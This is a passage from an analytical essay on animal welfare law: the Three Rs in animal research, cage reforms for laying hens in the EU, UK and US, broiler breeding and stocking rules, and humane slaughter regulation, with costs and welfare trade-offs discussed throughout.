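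The European total is a particularly poor guide to whether a given experiment needs fewer animals than it used to, because it changes for reasons that have little to do with that. Between 2018 and 2023, uses in one research category, animal behaviour and biology, fell by about 718,000, while uses for the preservation of species rose by about 486,000. Norwegian fish research caused most of the latest increase in the preservation figure. Without Norway, the total would have fallen by 8.2% between 2022 and 2023 rather than 4.9%, according to EARA, an association that speaks for animal research.

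Replacement has made substantial progress in a few areas. From 2018 to 2023, European uses of animals fell by 85% in safety tests on food and animal feed, by about 40% in tests for fever-causing contaminants and in batch potency tests, and by 30% in tests for skin irritation and corrosion. Companies run these tests because regulations require them, so once regulators accept another method and change the rule, most companies have no reason to keep using animals.

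Non-animal tests also tend to measure fairly simple things, such as whether a substance damages skin. No cell culture can stand in for a pregnancy, or for two years of exposure to a possible carcinogen. Animal use in these areas has grown, with reproductive toxicity tests up 44% since 2018, developmental toxicity tests up 41% and cancer tests up 25%.

In basic research, replacing animals depends on what applicants and reviewers know about the alternatives, because there are no required tests for officials to remove. British law has long allowed animal use only where no alternative exists. Yet the 2023 Rawle Report, as summarised by the UK government, found gaps in how reviewers considered replacement, largely because people at several stages of the process knew too little about the available methods.

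Of the three Rs, refinement has probably advanced most across laboratories. The evidence is indirect, because severe uses have fallen partly through gentler methods and partly because some harsh tests are no longer done. European laboratories ran 298,000 fewer batch potency tests in 2023 than in 2018, and nearly a fifth of such tests are severe. But refinement is more practical for researchers, who can give better pain relief or set an earlier endpoint without waiting for regulators in other countries. A researcher who does this keeps her experiment and may get better data, whereas replacement may require her to abandon a method on which she has built her career.

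Funders have supported work on replacement. Britain's National Centre for the 3Rs has supported nearly 550 research projects and early-career awards since 2004, almost three quarters of them on replacement. The EU has spent close to €1.5 billion on alternatives over two decades. Much of the difficulty comes after a new method has been invented. Somebody must pay to show that it is reliable, and regulators abroad must accept it too, since a company selling in several countries will keep doing the animal test if even one of them requires it. In Britain in 2025, only 1% of the procedures that companies carried out for regulators were done solely to meet British requirements.

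### The replacement plans of 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently promised to replace animal tests faster. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies. These drugs often act only on human targets, so researchers learn little from testing them on other species. The next month the US National Institutes of Health said it would prioritize funding for human-based research methods. The UK government described both plans in its own strategy that November and noted that the details had yet to be worked out.

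The British strategy aims to end the use of animals in science "in all but exceptional circumstances" but sets no date for this. It does set dates for particular tests. Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn* (2025) reports a promised cut of at least 35% by 2030 in certain drug tests on dogs and primates, and The Pharmaceutical Journal an aim to halve the use of both in heart-safety studies by the same year. The Home Office statistics for 2025 provide a baseline for some of these promises:

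| Test | British commitment | Use in Great Britain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants | Only non-animal methods by the end of 2025 | None |
| Skin irritation | Only non-animal methods by the end of 2026 | None for UK requirements |
| Eye irritation | Only non-animal methods by the end of 2026 | None for UK requirements |
| Skin sensitisation (allergy) | Only non-animal methods by the end of 2026 | 31 procedures on mice |
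| Forced swim test as a model of depression | No more licences | 93 forced-swim procedures on mice for all purposes, 53 of them in a water maze that tests memory |
| Some drug-safety studies on dogs and primates | Cuts of 35% to 50% by 2030 | No separate count, but experiments on dogs rose by 9% and on primates by 15% |

The government published its strategy with seven weeks of 2025 left, so it can't have caused the zeros or contributed much to the increases. The table does show that the earliest deadlines fell on tests that British laboratories had already given up or nearly given up. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, had removed the rabbit test in July 2025, four months before Britain promised to stop using it. The targets for dogs and primates will be a better measure of the strategy's effect, because those animals are still in regular use. In 2025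 laboratories carried out 2,889 procedures on dogs and 2,236 on primates, mostly to satisfy regulators.

Earlier pledges are another reason for caution. dvm360 (2025), a veterinary news outlet, dates Britain's first commitment to replacing animal tests to 2010.

The European Commission's roadmap of June 2026 covers chemical safety tests, which accounted for almost 40% of the more than 15 million animals that EU laboratories used for regulatory testing between 2015 and 2023. The Commission admits that "overall progress is too slow". The roadmap lists 22 actions, many of them workshops, reports and steering groups, but sets no date for ending animal tests. Its firmest promise is that, by the end of 2029, the Commission will adopt or propose the legal changes needed for the short-term measures. These measures include using computer models to predict whether a swallowed chemical is poisonous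 and using evident toxicity instead of death as a test endpoint.

Academics told Times Higher Education that the British targets were unrealistic and arbitrary, and one expert warned of a risk to patients. Sarah Bailey, a neuropharmacologist at the University of Bath who mostly supports the strategy, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that animal research would continue because "the alternatives are just not available". ECEAE, a European coalition of campaign groups, complains instead that laboratories still use animals where regulators already accept other methods. The coalition is right that progress is uneven, since animal use under the EU's industrial chemicals laws rose by 15% in 2023, to 174,634.

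### Do the Three Rs restrain animal use or protect it?

Defenders of the Three Rs can point to fewer severe experiments and to methods that British laboratories no longer use. They can add that the principles gave scientists a reason to cooperate. Researchers who would have fought an outright ban helped develop the blood-cell test that replaced the test on rabbits.

An abolitionist can accept all of this and still object that the Three Rs make animal research respectable. A scientist with a licence can say that independent reviewers have examined her work, found it necessary, and limited the pain it causes. The British government says it will continue to support "well justified and designed animal research where alternatives do not exist".

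The standard for replacing animal tests also favours continuing them. According to the European Commission, a method without animals must protect people and the environment as well as existing methods do. This is sensible for people who take medicines, but it means that people give up an animal test only when they expect to lose nothing. While scientists are unsure about a new method, they keep using animals. The main exception is the harm-benefit test, which can in principle stop an experiment that would have taught people something useful. The number of refusals would not show how often this happens, because applicants can revise or withdraw a weak proposal before it is rejected.

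To choose between these readings, we would need to know what would have happened without the Three Rs, and no country offers a clean comparison. If the Three Rs mainly made animal experiments respectable, we would expect animal use and severe suffering to hold steady or grow, but both have fallen across Europe since 2018. Still, the principles did not produce the recent timetables by themselves, since replacement had been part of British and European law for decades before these plans appeared. The EU roadmap followed a petition with more than 1.2 million signatures, and the British strategy followed a promise in the governing party's election manifesto.

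## The laying hen's cage: reforms and who pays for them

Giving a laboratory rat pain relief may also improve the scientist's data, but giving hens more room means fewer fit in the same building, and someone has to pay for the extra space. Cage laws therefore show how much people will pay to reduce suffering that makes their food cheaper.

### Cages and barns

The table compares the old barren cage with the minimum standards that now apply in the EU, as the Romanian news site G4Food reports them in *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*.

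| Housing | Minimum space per hen | What the hen can do |
|---|---|---|
| Barren cage (illegal since 2012) | 550 cm² | Stand, lie down, eat and drink, with no nest, perch or litter |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² is usable | Also perch, peck at some litter and lay in a nest, but not run, jump or flap |
| Barn | About 1,100 cm² (at most nine hens per square metre) | Walk about and spread her wings, but not go outside |
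| Free range | The same indoors, plus 4 m² outdoors | Also go outside during the day |

The enriched cage, which British farmers call a colony cage, gives each hen about a third more space than the barren cage did. It can hold up to 80 birds, which share six square metres at the legal minimum.

A barn solves only some of a hen's problems. The red junglefowl, her wild ancestor, lays 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays 266 on average. Much of the calcium for the shells comes out of her bones, which makes her prone to osteoporosis and fractures. Standing still in a cage weakens her bones further. A hen in a barn gets more exercise, but she is the same breed and lays about as many eggs.

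### The European Union's two attempts

The hen directive gave farmers more than twelve years to get rid of barren cages. Thirteen member states had still not fully complied when the deadline came, and the European Commission began legal proceedings against them. Many farmers replaced barren cages with enriched ones and now face a second conversion. In 2025 enriched cages held about 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

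Pressure for the second conversion came from a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the Commission must consider once it has a million signatures. "End the Cage Age" collected about 1.4 million for ending the use of cages for hens, sows, calves, rabbits, quails, ducks and geese. In June 2021 the European Parliament backed a ban by 2027, by 558 votes to 37 with 85 abstentions, as ANSA reported in *Risoluzione Pe contro gabbie negli allevamenti* (2021). Later that month the Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023.

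The Commission missed that date and would not set another, so the organisers sued in March 2024. In October 2025 it left cages out of its work programme for new legislation in 2026. Asked why, officials pointed to a consultation that was still open and to the programme's focus on competitiveness, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission fails to explain lack of animal welfare proposals in work programme*.

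The European Commission returned to the issue of cages in its Livestock Strategy, adopted on 7 July 2026. It promised proposals for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by mid-2027, with transition periods and financial support, but the strategy itself created no legal obligations. The Commission also aimed to make livestock farming more profitable, find new export markets, and bring farms back to regions that are losing them (The Brussels Times, *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*).

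On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled for the petitioners. The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* explains that the Commission must give citizens an up-to-date timetable for as long as it intends to act. The victory is limited because the court did not order a ban on cages and, by its reasoning, the Commission could end this duty by dropping the plan. The Commission can also appeal.

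By then a draft of the hen proposal had leaked. It would require new or refurbished buildings to be cage-free within a year of taking effect, but let existing cage farms keep their cages for 12 years, until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. It would also phase out the killing of male chicks at hatcheries and set comparable welfare requirements for imported poultry products. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had not adopted the proposal. Its animal welfare commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, had confirmed that it planned to do so on 9 December, according to Infobae's *El fin de las jaulas en las granjas, cada vez más cerca* (2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the final law, so the 12-year period could still change.

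Olga Kikou, a substitute member of the petition's committee, objects that the draft "gives 12 years to an industry already nearly two thirds cage-free". Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști* reports a different complaint from Copa-Cogeca, European farmers' main lobby, which says that the Livestock Strategy describes conversion as expensive but contains no credible plan to fund it. The article also reports that some egg farms have shown that conversion can take five years if money is set aside for it.

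### The British plan

Britain kept the EU's cage standards after Brexit and may now move faster than the EU. Its Animal Welfare Strategy of December 2025 included commitments on caged hens, puppy farming and the crates in which sows give birth. In January 2026 the government opened a consultation on ending the use of colony cages by January 2032, as Simpson (2026) reported in *Government sets out laying hen and lamb welfare plans*. The proposal would also ban farmers from installing new ones from January 2027. About 39,000 people and organisations responded. In October ministers said they were still analysing the responses and expected to decide before the end of the year.

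Colony cages supply just over 20% of Britain's shell eggs. Aldi, Asda, Tesco, Morrisons and Sainsbury's had all promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens before the consultation began. The government presented these promises as a reason for the ban. They also meant that farmers with colony cages were already losing their largest customers.

### California's laws and the challenges to them

The United States has no federal law on how farmers must house hens, so reform has come through the states. California voters approved a first housing standard, Proposition 2, in 2008. A 2010 state law extended it to eggs produced outside California. Proposition 12, which 63% of voters supported in 2018, barred shops from selling eggs from caged hens. Six other states have similar laws, according to the Center for Humane Economy's *Federal Judge Tosses Justice Department Attack on California Laws*.

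Regulating sales as well as farms greatly changes who pays. If California had only banned cages on its own farms, supermarkets could have bought cheaper eggs from other states. Californian farmers would have lost business, and hens would have stayed in cages elsewhere. Under a sales ban, farmers in other states must either stop using cages or give up the Californian market.

Farmers in other states objected to Proposition 12, which also covers pork. The National Pork Producers Council argued that California was unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond its borders, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

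The Trump administration then tried another argument, claiming in a July 2025 complaint that a 1970 federal egg inspection law overrides California's rules because it forbids states to add their own requirements (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 without deciding whether the federal law overrides California's. He found that the department had not shown how California's law injured the federal government, which it must do before it can sue (Law&Crime, *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*). On 2 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the revived case and let California appeal at once on whether the government may sue (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). Five days later, a judge in Michigan dismissed a similar federal suit against that state's cage-free law, though the government may file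 an amended complaint (Konnath, 2026, *Trump Admin Challenge To Mich. Egg Rules Tossed For Now*).

Congress could also stop states from enforcing housing standards on livestock products from other states. In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a clause that would do this, called Save Our Bacon. Most of the argument about the clause concerns pork. The Senate's version of the bill leaves it out, and Congress had not settled the matter by the end of November (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*).

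### Company pledges

Campaigners have also gone directly to the companies that buy eggs. Many food companies promised to use only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025, and the charity Compassion in World Farming tracks these promises in its EggTrack report. In the latest edition, the average transition worldwide was 79%, up from 64% earlier, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*, though that average may include firms that have barely started.

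Nearly half of all eggs in the United States came from cage-free hens by July 2025, according to the campaigner Wayne Pacelle, quoted in The Fence Post's *Trump sues California over egg law, citing prices*. Company promises and state laws both contributed to the increase in cage-free eggs, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Shoppers can put pressure on companies only if they know what they are buying. In the EU, a code on each egg shows how the hen was kept, but labels on pasta, mayonnaise and biscuits don't have to include this information. Many dried and liquid eggs come from outside the EU. A ban on cages would cover the European eggs in these products, but it would cover the imported ones only if the import rules remain after the negotiations.

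### What a dozen eggs would cost

The Commission's leaked draft estimates that the reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, or 3.6 cents a dozen. About a third of this comes from no longer killing male chicks, and most of the remaining amount, roughly 2.4 cents a dozen, comes from giving up cages.

This could be the extra cost of eggs from farms that convert, or an average over all European eggs, most of which come from hens that are already out of cages. If it is an average, each conversion costs about three times as much. The table shows both calculations for a farm with 100,000 caged hens that each lay 266 eggs a year.

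| Extra cost of giving up cages | If the estimate covers converted farms | If it is an average over all EU eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Per dozen eggs | 2.4 cents | 7 cents |
| Per hen per year | €0.53 | €1.54 |
| For the whole farm per year | €53,000 | €154,000 |

According to the draft, shop prices would rise by 0.53%, or 1.6 cents on a box of twelve that sells for €3. If both estimates refer to the same eggs, shoppers would pay less than half of the extra 3.6 cents, and farmers, packers and shops would absorb the other 2 cents. All these figures are provisional, and some farms will face much higher costs than others.

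Farmers resist even these small costs because they have to pay for a new barn before it produces any eggs. A farmer who converts alone also can't charge more while his neighbours sell caged eggs at the old price. A law that makes everyone convert lets the market price rise, so shoppers pay more of the cost. This works only if imports have to meet the same standard, which is why both farmers and campaigners care about import rules. Eurogroup for Animals, a coalition of animal protection organisations, also wants buyers to offer farmers long contracts at fair prices.

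A long transition lowers the cost to farmers, who can use their cages until the cages wear out, but it keeps hens caged for longer. If farms converted at a steady rate over 12 years, hens would spend another 810 million or so hen-years in cages (one hen-year is one hen caged for a year). The figure would be about 340 million if farms converted over five years.

### Did California's law raise prices?

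The federal government says California's reform raised egg prices. The USDA (2025), the US agriculture department, objected that Californians "are forced to buy more expensive eggs". The Justice Department's complaint cites an article in a Purdue University journal of undergraduate research as evidence of this effect.

The national price of eggs is a poor guide to who pays for cage reforms. CBS News reports in *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* that a dozen eggs cost well under $3 for years, then reached $4.80 in January 2023 and $6.22 in March 2025. Bird flu had killed millions of hens, and prices fell after the second peak even though the cage laws stayed in force. The Justice Department also suspected price coordination, and in July 2026 it and more than a dozen states reached a proposed settlement with three large producers over claims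 that the companies had worked together to push prices up.

None of this shows that the laws were free. Cage-free eggs cost more to produce, and a steady extra cost of a few cents could easily be hidden by price swings of several dollars. To measure it, an economist would have to compare prices in California with those in similar states before and after each rule took effect, and separate out the effect of the outbreaks.

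SAN's *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that the National Pork Producers Council cites a North Dakota State University study, which found that California prices for pork products covered by Proposition 12 rose by nearly 20%. Critics call this figure overstated. It also cannot be applied to eggs, because sow housing and hen housing have different costs.

According to Fortune (2025), Humane World for Animals, the group behind Proposition 12, blames bird flu and other factors for the rise in egg prices and says that much of the industry went cage-free anyway because consumers wanted it. But the laws achieved less than their supporters usually claim if consumer demand caused most of this change. If the laws caused most of it, they probably forced some people to buy more expensive eggs than they would have chosen.

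### Do reforms pass only when they pay?

Francione's property argument implies that legislators will pass a welfare reform when it helps the animals' owners by making production more efficient or the product easier to sell. The hen reforms only partly support this.

Some rules probably do pay for themselves. Even without the 1999 directive, a competent farmer would do most of the inspecting and disinfecting it requires, because sick hens lay fewer eggs. These rules fit Francione's argument well, but they change little. The ban on barren cages is harder to explain by efficiency. If more space had raised profits, farmers would not have needed a law and twelve years' notice to provide it.

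Other improvements sell at a premium. Free-range and organic farmers can charge more because shoppers can see what they are paying for from the code on the egg. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer and co-founder of a group that opposes Save Our Bacon, gets about 5% more for the pigs he sells in California than elsewhere. The law created this premium by keeping cheaper pork out of the state.

At first, California's egg laws look like a reform imposed at an economic loss. In its complaint, the Justice Department describes the banned methods as widespread and says they "helped keep eggs affordable". If that is right, Californians outlawed a productive way of farming, and most of the farmers affected had not asked them to. A shopper who buys the cheapest eggs may still vote to ban cages, because the ban applies to everyone else too and raises the price she pays per box only slightly.

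A defender of Francione could reply that governments usually wait until the market has made most of the change. Britain proposed its ban when cages supplied about a fifth of shell eggs and the big supermarkets had already turned against them. The Commission drafted its own when nearly two thirds of hens were out of cages, and it still offered the remaining farmers 12 years to switch. This explains the timing in 2025 and 2026 well. It works less well for the 1999 directive, which outlawed equipment that farmers across Europe were still using and started much of the change that the market later continued.

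Farmers' interests also change once they have converted to cage-free barns. Nancy Barr, who runs Michigan's poultry farmers' association, says in Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026) that farmers there "spent millions and millions of dollars" on new barns. She was "very happy" when the federal challenge failed. Repeal would expose her members to competition from cheaper caged eggs just after they had paid to give up cages. Maxwell, who fears the same thing, told Moynihan he could lose his market. Anyone who looked only at which rules farmers support today would therefore see a close match between welfare and profit, and could miss that the law helped create it.

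The productivity and marketing explanation holds only in a weaker form, which is that cage reforms pass when the cost is small and shared by many people. The Commission estimates that ending cages would raise the price of a box of eggs by about half of one percent. The reforms also allow the business itself to continue. In the same strategy, the Commission promised both to phase out cages and to help livestock farmers sell more abroad.

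## The meat chicken: more law and more intensive farming

Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, are different breeds from laying hens and live differently. European farmers keep thousands of them loose on the floor of a shed and send them to slaughter at about five weeks old. Broiler farming intensified over a long period while lawmakers were writing rules for farm animals. Intensification means getting more output from each animal, building or worker, usually through breeding, confinement and scale.

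| Period | Welfare law | Chicken farming |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Britain's cruelty statute of 1911 | A chicken needs 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight. Americans eat 9.4 kg of chicken each a year (1950) |
| 1990s | EU rules for all farm animals (1998) and for laying hens (1999) | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 2005–2007 | The Animal Welfare Act in England and Wales (2006), EU rules for broilers (2007) | Americans eat 39.2 kg each (2005). The world farms about 62 billion land animals a year (2006) |
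| 2012–2026 | The end of barren cages in the EU (2012), California's Proposition 12 (2018), a promised revision of the EU broiler rules (2026) | 5 to 6 weeks. The world slaughters more than 70 billion chickens a year, 9.6 billion of them in the United States |

The growing times come from *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, and the world total for chickens comes from Compassion in Food Business' *Global Broiler Chicken Production* (2023). American slaughterhouses killed 9.58 billion young chickens in 2025, about 1% more than in 2024, according to USDA's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). PoultryMed's *Eurostat 2025 Report* (2026) puts EU poultry meat production at 14.1 million tonnes in 2024, 6% more than in 2023. That would be roughly six billion birds at the American yield of 2.3 kg of meat each, though European chickens are probably smaller and the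 tonnage includes turkeys and ducks.

Counts of all farmed land animals differ, but both show an increase. A campaigners' article in The Brussels Times reports that the number rose 53% between 2006 and 2023, to nearly 95 billion. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, gives a lower total of 87.9 billion slaughtered in 2024, up 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of these animals are chickens, and the number slaughtered per person has risen steadily since 1960.

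None of this shows that welfare laws caused the growth. The growth could easily have led to the laws, since people had less reason to ask for broiler rules when there were fewer broilers.

### Breeding a faster chicken

A modern broiler might grow quickly because of its genes or because farmers feed it better. Researchers at the University of Alberta could separate these effects because the university keeps flocks that nobody has selectively bred since 1957 and 1978. They raised 180 chicks from each of these strains and 180 from a 2005 commercial strain, the Ross 308, for 56 days in the same housing with unlimited amounts of the same modern feed.

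| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained | Feed per kg of breast meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.9 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.1 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.9 kg | 9.4 kg |

The 2005 birds ended up 4.6 times as heavy as the 1957 birds. The feed followed recommendations for the Ross 308, which may have held the older strains back a little, and the 1957 birds also wasted a lot of it. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap.

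Breeders can change chickens this fast because they have many birds to choose the best from. A hen has about 120 offspring a year and a cockerel close to 1,000, while a cow may have one calf.

The rest of the bird's body has not always developed as fast as its muscles. The 1957 chickens stood upright with their necks extended, while the 2005 chickens stood with their legs further apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance the extra weight in front. Selection for growth has also increased skeletal defects.

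More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart has to pump more blood through the lungs. If the blood vessels in the lungs can't carry the extra blood, pressure rises and strains the right side of the heart. Its valves may then leak, blood backs up, and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) reviews a study that measured how much the heart's main pumping chamber narrows with each beat. It narrowed by 43% in Leghorns, a laying breed, by 39% in healthy broilers and by 22% in broilers with ascites. Some broilers that looked normal already had leaking valves. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* cites a comparison of two broiler strains in which the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites.

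Kościów and colleagues warn against concluding that fast growth inevitably damages the heart or blood vessels. They also describe a broiler population in which about two years of further breeding cut "wooden breast", a hardening of the breast muscle, by 18% while breast yield rose slightly. Breeders who select against such harm can apparently reduce some of it without reducing the meat yield.

### What the EU's broiler rules limit

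The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) sets the EU's minimum rules for broilers. Ministers adopted it by qualified majority, with only Austria voting against, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of chickens kept for meat production*. The directive exempts farms with fewer than 500 chickens, breeding flocks, hatcheries, and free-range and organic birds. Other farms must provide dry litter, enough light, and at least six hours of darkness a day for most of the birds' lives. They must also inspect the chickens twice a day and treat or immediately kill any that are likely to suffer because they are badly injured or struggle to walk.

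The main limit is on stocking density, the total weight of live birds per square metre of floor. The basic limit is 33 kg, but member states may allow more if the farmer meets extra conditions. The middle column below converts each limit into floor space for a 2.2 kg bird, a typical slaughter weight.

| Maximum density | Floor per bird | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 33 kg/m² | 667 cm² | The basic rules |
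| 39 kg/m² | 564 cm² | The farmer also notifies officials, documents the shed and its equipment, and keeps ammonia, carbon dioxide, heat and humidity within limits |
| 42 kg/m² | 524 cm² | Officials have also found no breaches for two years, the farmer follows a guide to good practice, and deaths stay below a set rate in seven flocks in a row |

At a stocking density of 42 kilograms per square metre, a broiler about to go to slaughter has slightly less floor space than a hen had in a barren cage. This comparison makes the cage look better than it was, because broilers can walk around the shed and have much more room when they are small. For a flock slaughtered at 35 days, the permitted death rate is 3.1%, or about 460 birds in a shed of 15,000.

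A farmer who keeps the air clean and loses few birds earns a higher limit and can put more birds in the same shed. This has some scientific basis, since the EU's expert committee found in 2000 that a good indoor climate reduces the harm from crowding.

The same committee found that the growth rate of the breeds then in use was "not accompanied by a satisfactory level of animal welfare and health". The Council repeated this finding in the directive's preamble but set no limit on growth rate. It postponed any rule on genetics until the European Food Safety Authority had given its opinion, and told the Commission to report by the end of 2010. Farmers have to record the breed of their chickens, "if known", but may keep any breed.

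This omission lets a farmer intensify without breaking the density limit. Suppose a farmer fills a 1,000-square-metre shed to 33 kilograms per square metre with 2.2 kg birds, or 15,000 birds a flock. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* reports that current fast-growing breeds reach that weight in 34 to 35 days, and models a slower bird that takes 56 days. If cleaning the shed takes ten days between flocks, the farmer can raise about 122,000 fast-growing birds a year or 83,000 slower ones under the same density limit.

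### The English case on fast-growing breeds

England does have a rule about breeding. Paragraph 29 of a schedule to its 2007 farm regulations allows people to keep an animal for farming only if they can reasonably expect, based on its genes or physical traits, that keeping it will not harm its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, an animal protection charity, argued that the government had misread this rule when it allowed farmers to keep fast-growing chickens.

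The High Court dismissed the claim in *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2023). The Grocer reports that, on the court's reading, it was up to farmers to keep the birds in suitable conditions "without any obvious or deleterious effect" on them.

The charity lost again in December 2024, but the Court of Appeal read the rule much more strictly (*Humane League UK v Secretary of State*, 2024). Paragraph 29 prohibits keeping a breed whose genes harm it in ways that better conditions cannot fix. The harm does not have to be obvious, though minor or brief harm doesn't count. In *Ford v Wiley*, Hawkins had weighed the pain of dehorning against its purpose, but paragraph 29 allows no such weighing, so a farmer cannot defend the breed by pointing to its productivity.

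The judges did not decide whether fast-growing chickens are such a breed. The government disputed the trials the charity relied on, and the court said it could not settle the science. It also noted that anyone keeping these birds should at least know about the controversy and take steps to inform themselves. A later court could use this reading of the law against a farmer, but only if someone brings a case and proves that the harm comes from the breed rather than from how the birds are housed.

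Campaigners told The Grocer that the ruling could still bring "seismic change for billions of chickens". It has not shrunk the industry so far. British slaughterhouses killed 94.6 million broilers in May 2026, 1% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Monthly statistics on the activity of UK hatcheries and UK poultry slaughterhouses* (2026). That count doesn't separate fast-growing breeds from slower-growing ones, so it can't show whether farmers have begun to switch.

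Cost is one reason to expect resistance. The modelled slower-growing bird needs 27% more feed energy to reach slaughter weight. Feed makes up about two thirds of the cost of producing chicken, so the extra feed alone would raise that cost by about 18%. Shop prices would rise by less, but probably by much more than the Commission expects for cage-free eggs. If reforms pass when they are cheap, as the egg laws suggest, a breed limit should be much harder to pass than a cage ban.

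A slower-growing bird also lives 60% longer for the same amount of meat. If every day counts equally, changing breeds reduces total suffering only if the average day becomes more than 37.5% less bad. Campaigners for slower-growing breeds presumably think it does. They may well be right about birds that would otherwise have gone lame or developed heart failure, but the case is weaker for birds that would have stayed healthy.

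### Why the law and the industry can grow together

Welfare rules mostly govern how farmers keep each animal. None of the broiler rules limits how many sheds a farmer may build or how many chickens a country may eat. The Council's stated reasons for the 2007 directive included "the rational development of the sector", so it intended the rules for an industry that would continue and perhaps expand.

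Breeding made chicken cheaper to produce, and people bought more of it. In the United States, poultry prices rose at half the rate of other consumer prices between 1960 and 2004.

Chicken production has also grown relative to beef. The Poultry Site's *EU livestock numbers fall as price volatility reshapes markets* (2026) reports that the EU's cattle herd shrank by 10% between 2009 and 2024, to 72 million animals. By 2024 the EU was producing more than twice as much poultry meat as beef, according to The Cattle Site's *EU meat production shifts as poultry grows and red meat declines* (2026).

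This shift multiplies the number of animals even if people eat no more meat. If one bullock yields 300 kg of beef, it takes about 130 chickens to replace it. Together, those chickens live for about 12 years, compared with perhaps two for the bullock. Someone who thinks a chicken's bad day matters a tenth as much as a bullock's could still call this an improvement, but if their days count equally, it is a large increase in animal life spent on farms.

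Total suffering is the number of animals multiplied by their average suffering. Suppose that before a welfare law, 100 chickens each suffer 10 units over their lives. The law then cuts each chicken's suffering to 8 units, while the flock grows by 53%, the rise that campaigners report for farmed land animals between 2006 and 2023.

| | Chickens | Suffering per chicken | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
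| Before the law | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Later, with the law | 153 | 8 | 1,224 |
| Later, without the law | 153 | 10 | 1,530 |

Each chicken suffers 20% less, but total suffering is still 22% higher. To keep the total from rising, the law would have had to cut each bird's suffering by about 35%. The units are invented, but the arithmetic works with any units.

### Would things have been worse without the law?

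A defender of welfare law would point to the last row of the table. Demand and breeding would have increased the number of chickens anyway, so the fair comparison is with a world with the same number of birds and no law. On that comparison, the law prevented a fifth of the suffering. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the law improved the birds' lives without affecting how many there were.

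Member states may set stricter limits than the directive does, so researchers could test the first assumption by comparing countries that kept the basic 33 kilograms with countries that allowed 39 or 42. They could look at deaths, lameness and skin sores on the feet before and after the rules took effect in June 2010. They would have to compare flocks of the same breed, because a switch to faster-growing birds during those years could hide a real benefit of the law. The directive makes farmers report death rates to the slaughterhouse only for flocks kept above 33 kilograms, so the records may lack the less crowded flocks that researchers would most want for comparison.

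The second assumption is harder to test. A costly rule raises the price of chicken, which should lead people to eat less of it, unless shops import cheaper birds from countries without the rule. A rule could also increase sales by reassuring shoppers who would otherwise have stopped buying chicken. To separate these effects, an economist would need to compare changes in chicken consumption, including imports, between countries that tightened their rules and similar countries that did not.

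## The slaughterhouse: humane slaughter rules and laws against filming

The broiler directive governs how farmers keep chickens, while separate laws govern how people kill them and other farm animals. These laws permit the killing and are meant to remove the pain, as Bentham's view of animals would suggest. Most people never see how well the laws work, and some American states have made it a crime to check by filming undercover.

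### What humane slaughter law requires

The central rule is that workers must stun an animal, or make it unconscious, before they cut its throat and let it bleed to death. In the United States, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires workers to make cattle, pigs, sheep and "other livestock" insensible to pain before they shackle, hoist or cut them. The act originally applied only to companies that sold meat to the federal government, but Congress extended it in 1978 to all federally inspected slaughterhouses. Religious slaughter without stunning remains legal.

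The Act doesn't mention poultry, and the US Department of Agriculture does not count birds as livestock. American slaughterhouses kill far more chickens than any other animal, so the Act leaves out well over nine in ten of the land animals they kill.

The EU's slaughter regulation of 2009 does cover poultry, though it too exempts religious slaughter. It defines stunning as a process that causes unconsciousness "without pain" and lists the methods that slaughterhouses may use. For pigs these include a bolt fired into the skull, an electric current through the brain, and several gases. One of the gases, carbon dioxide at high concentration, causes pain, so the regulation permits a method that does not meet its own definition of stunning. Britain kept the regulation after Brexit.

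### Carbon dioxide stunning of pigs

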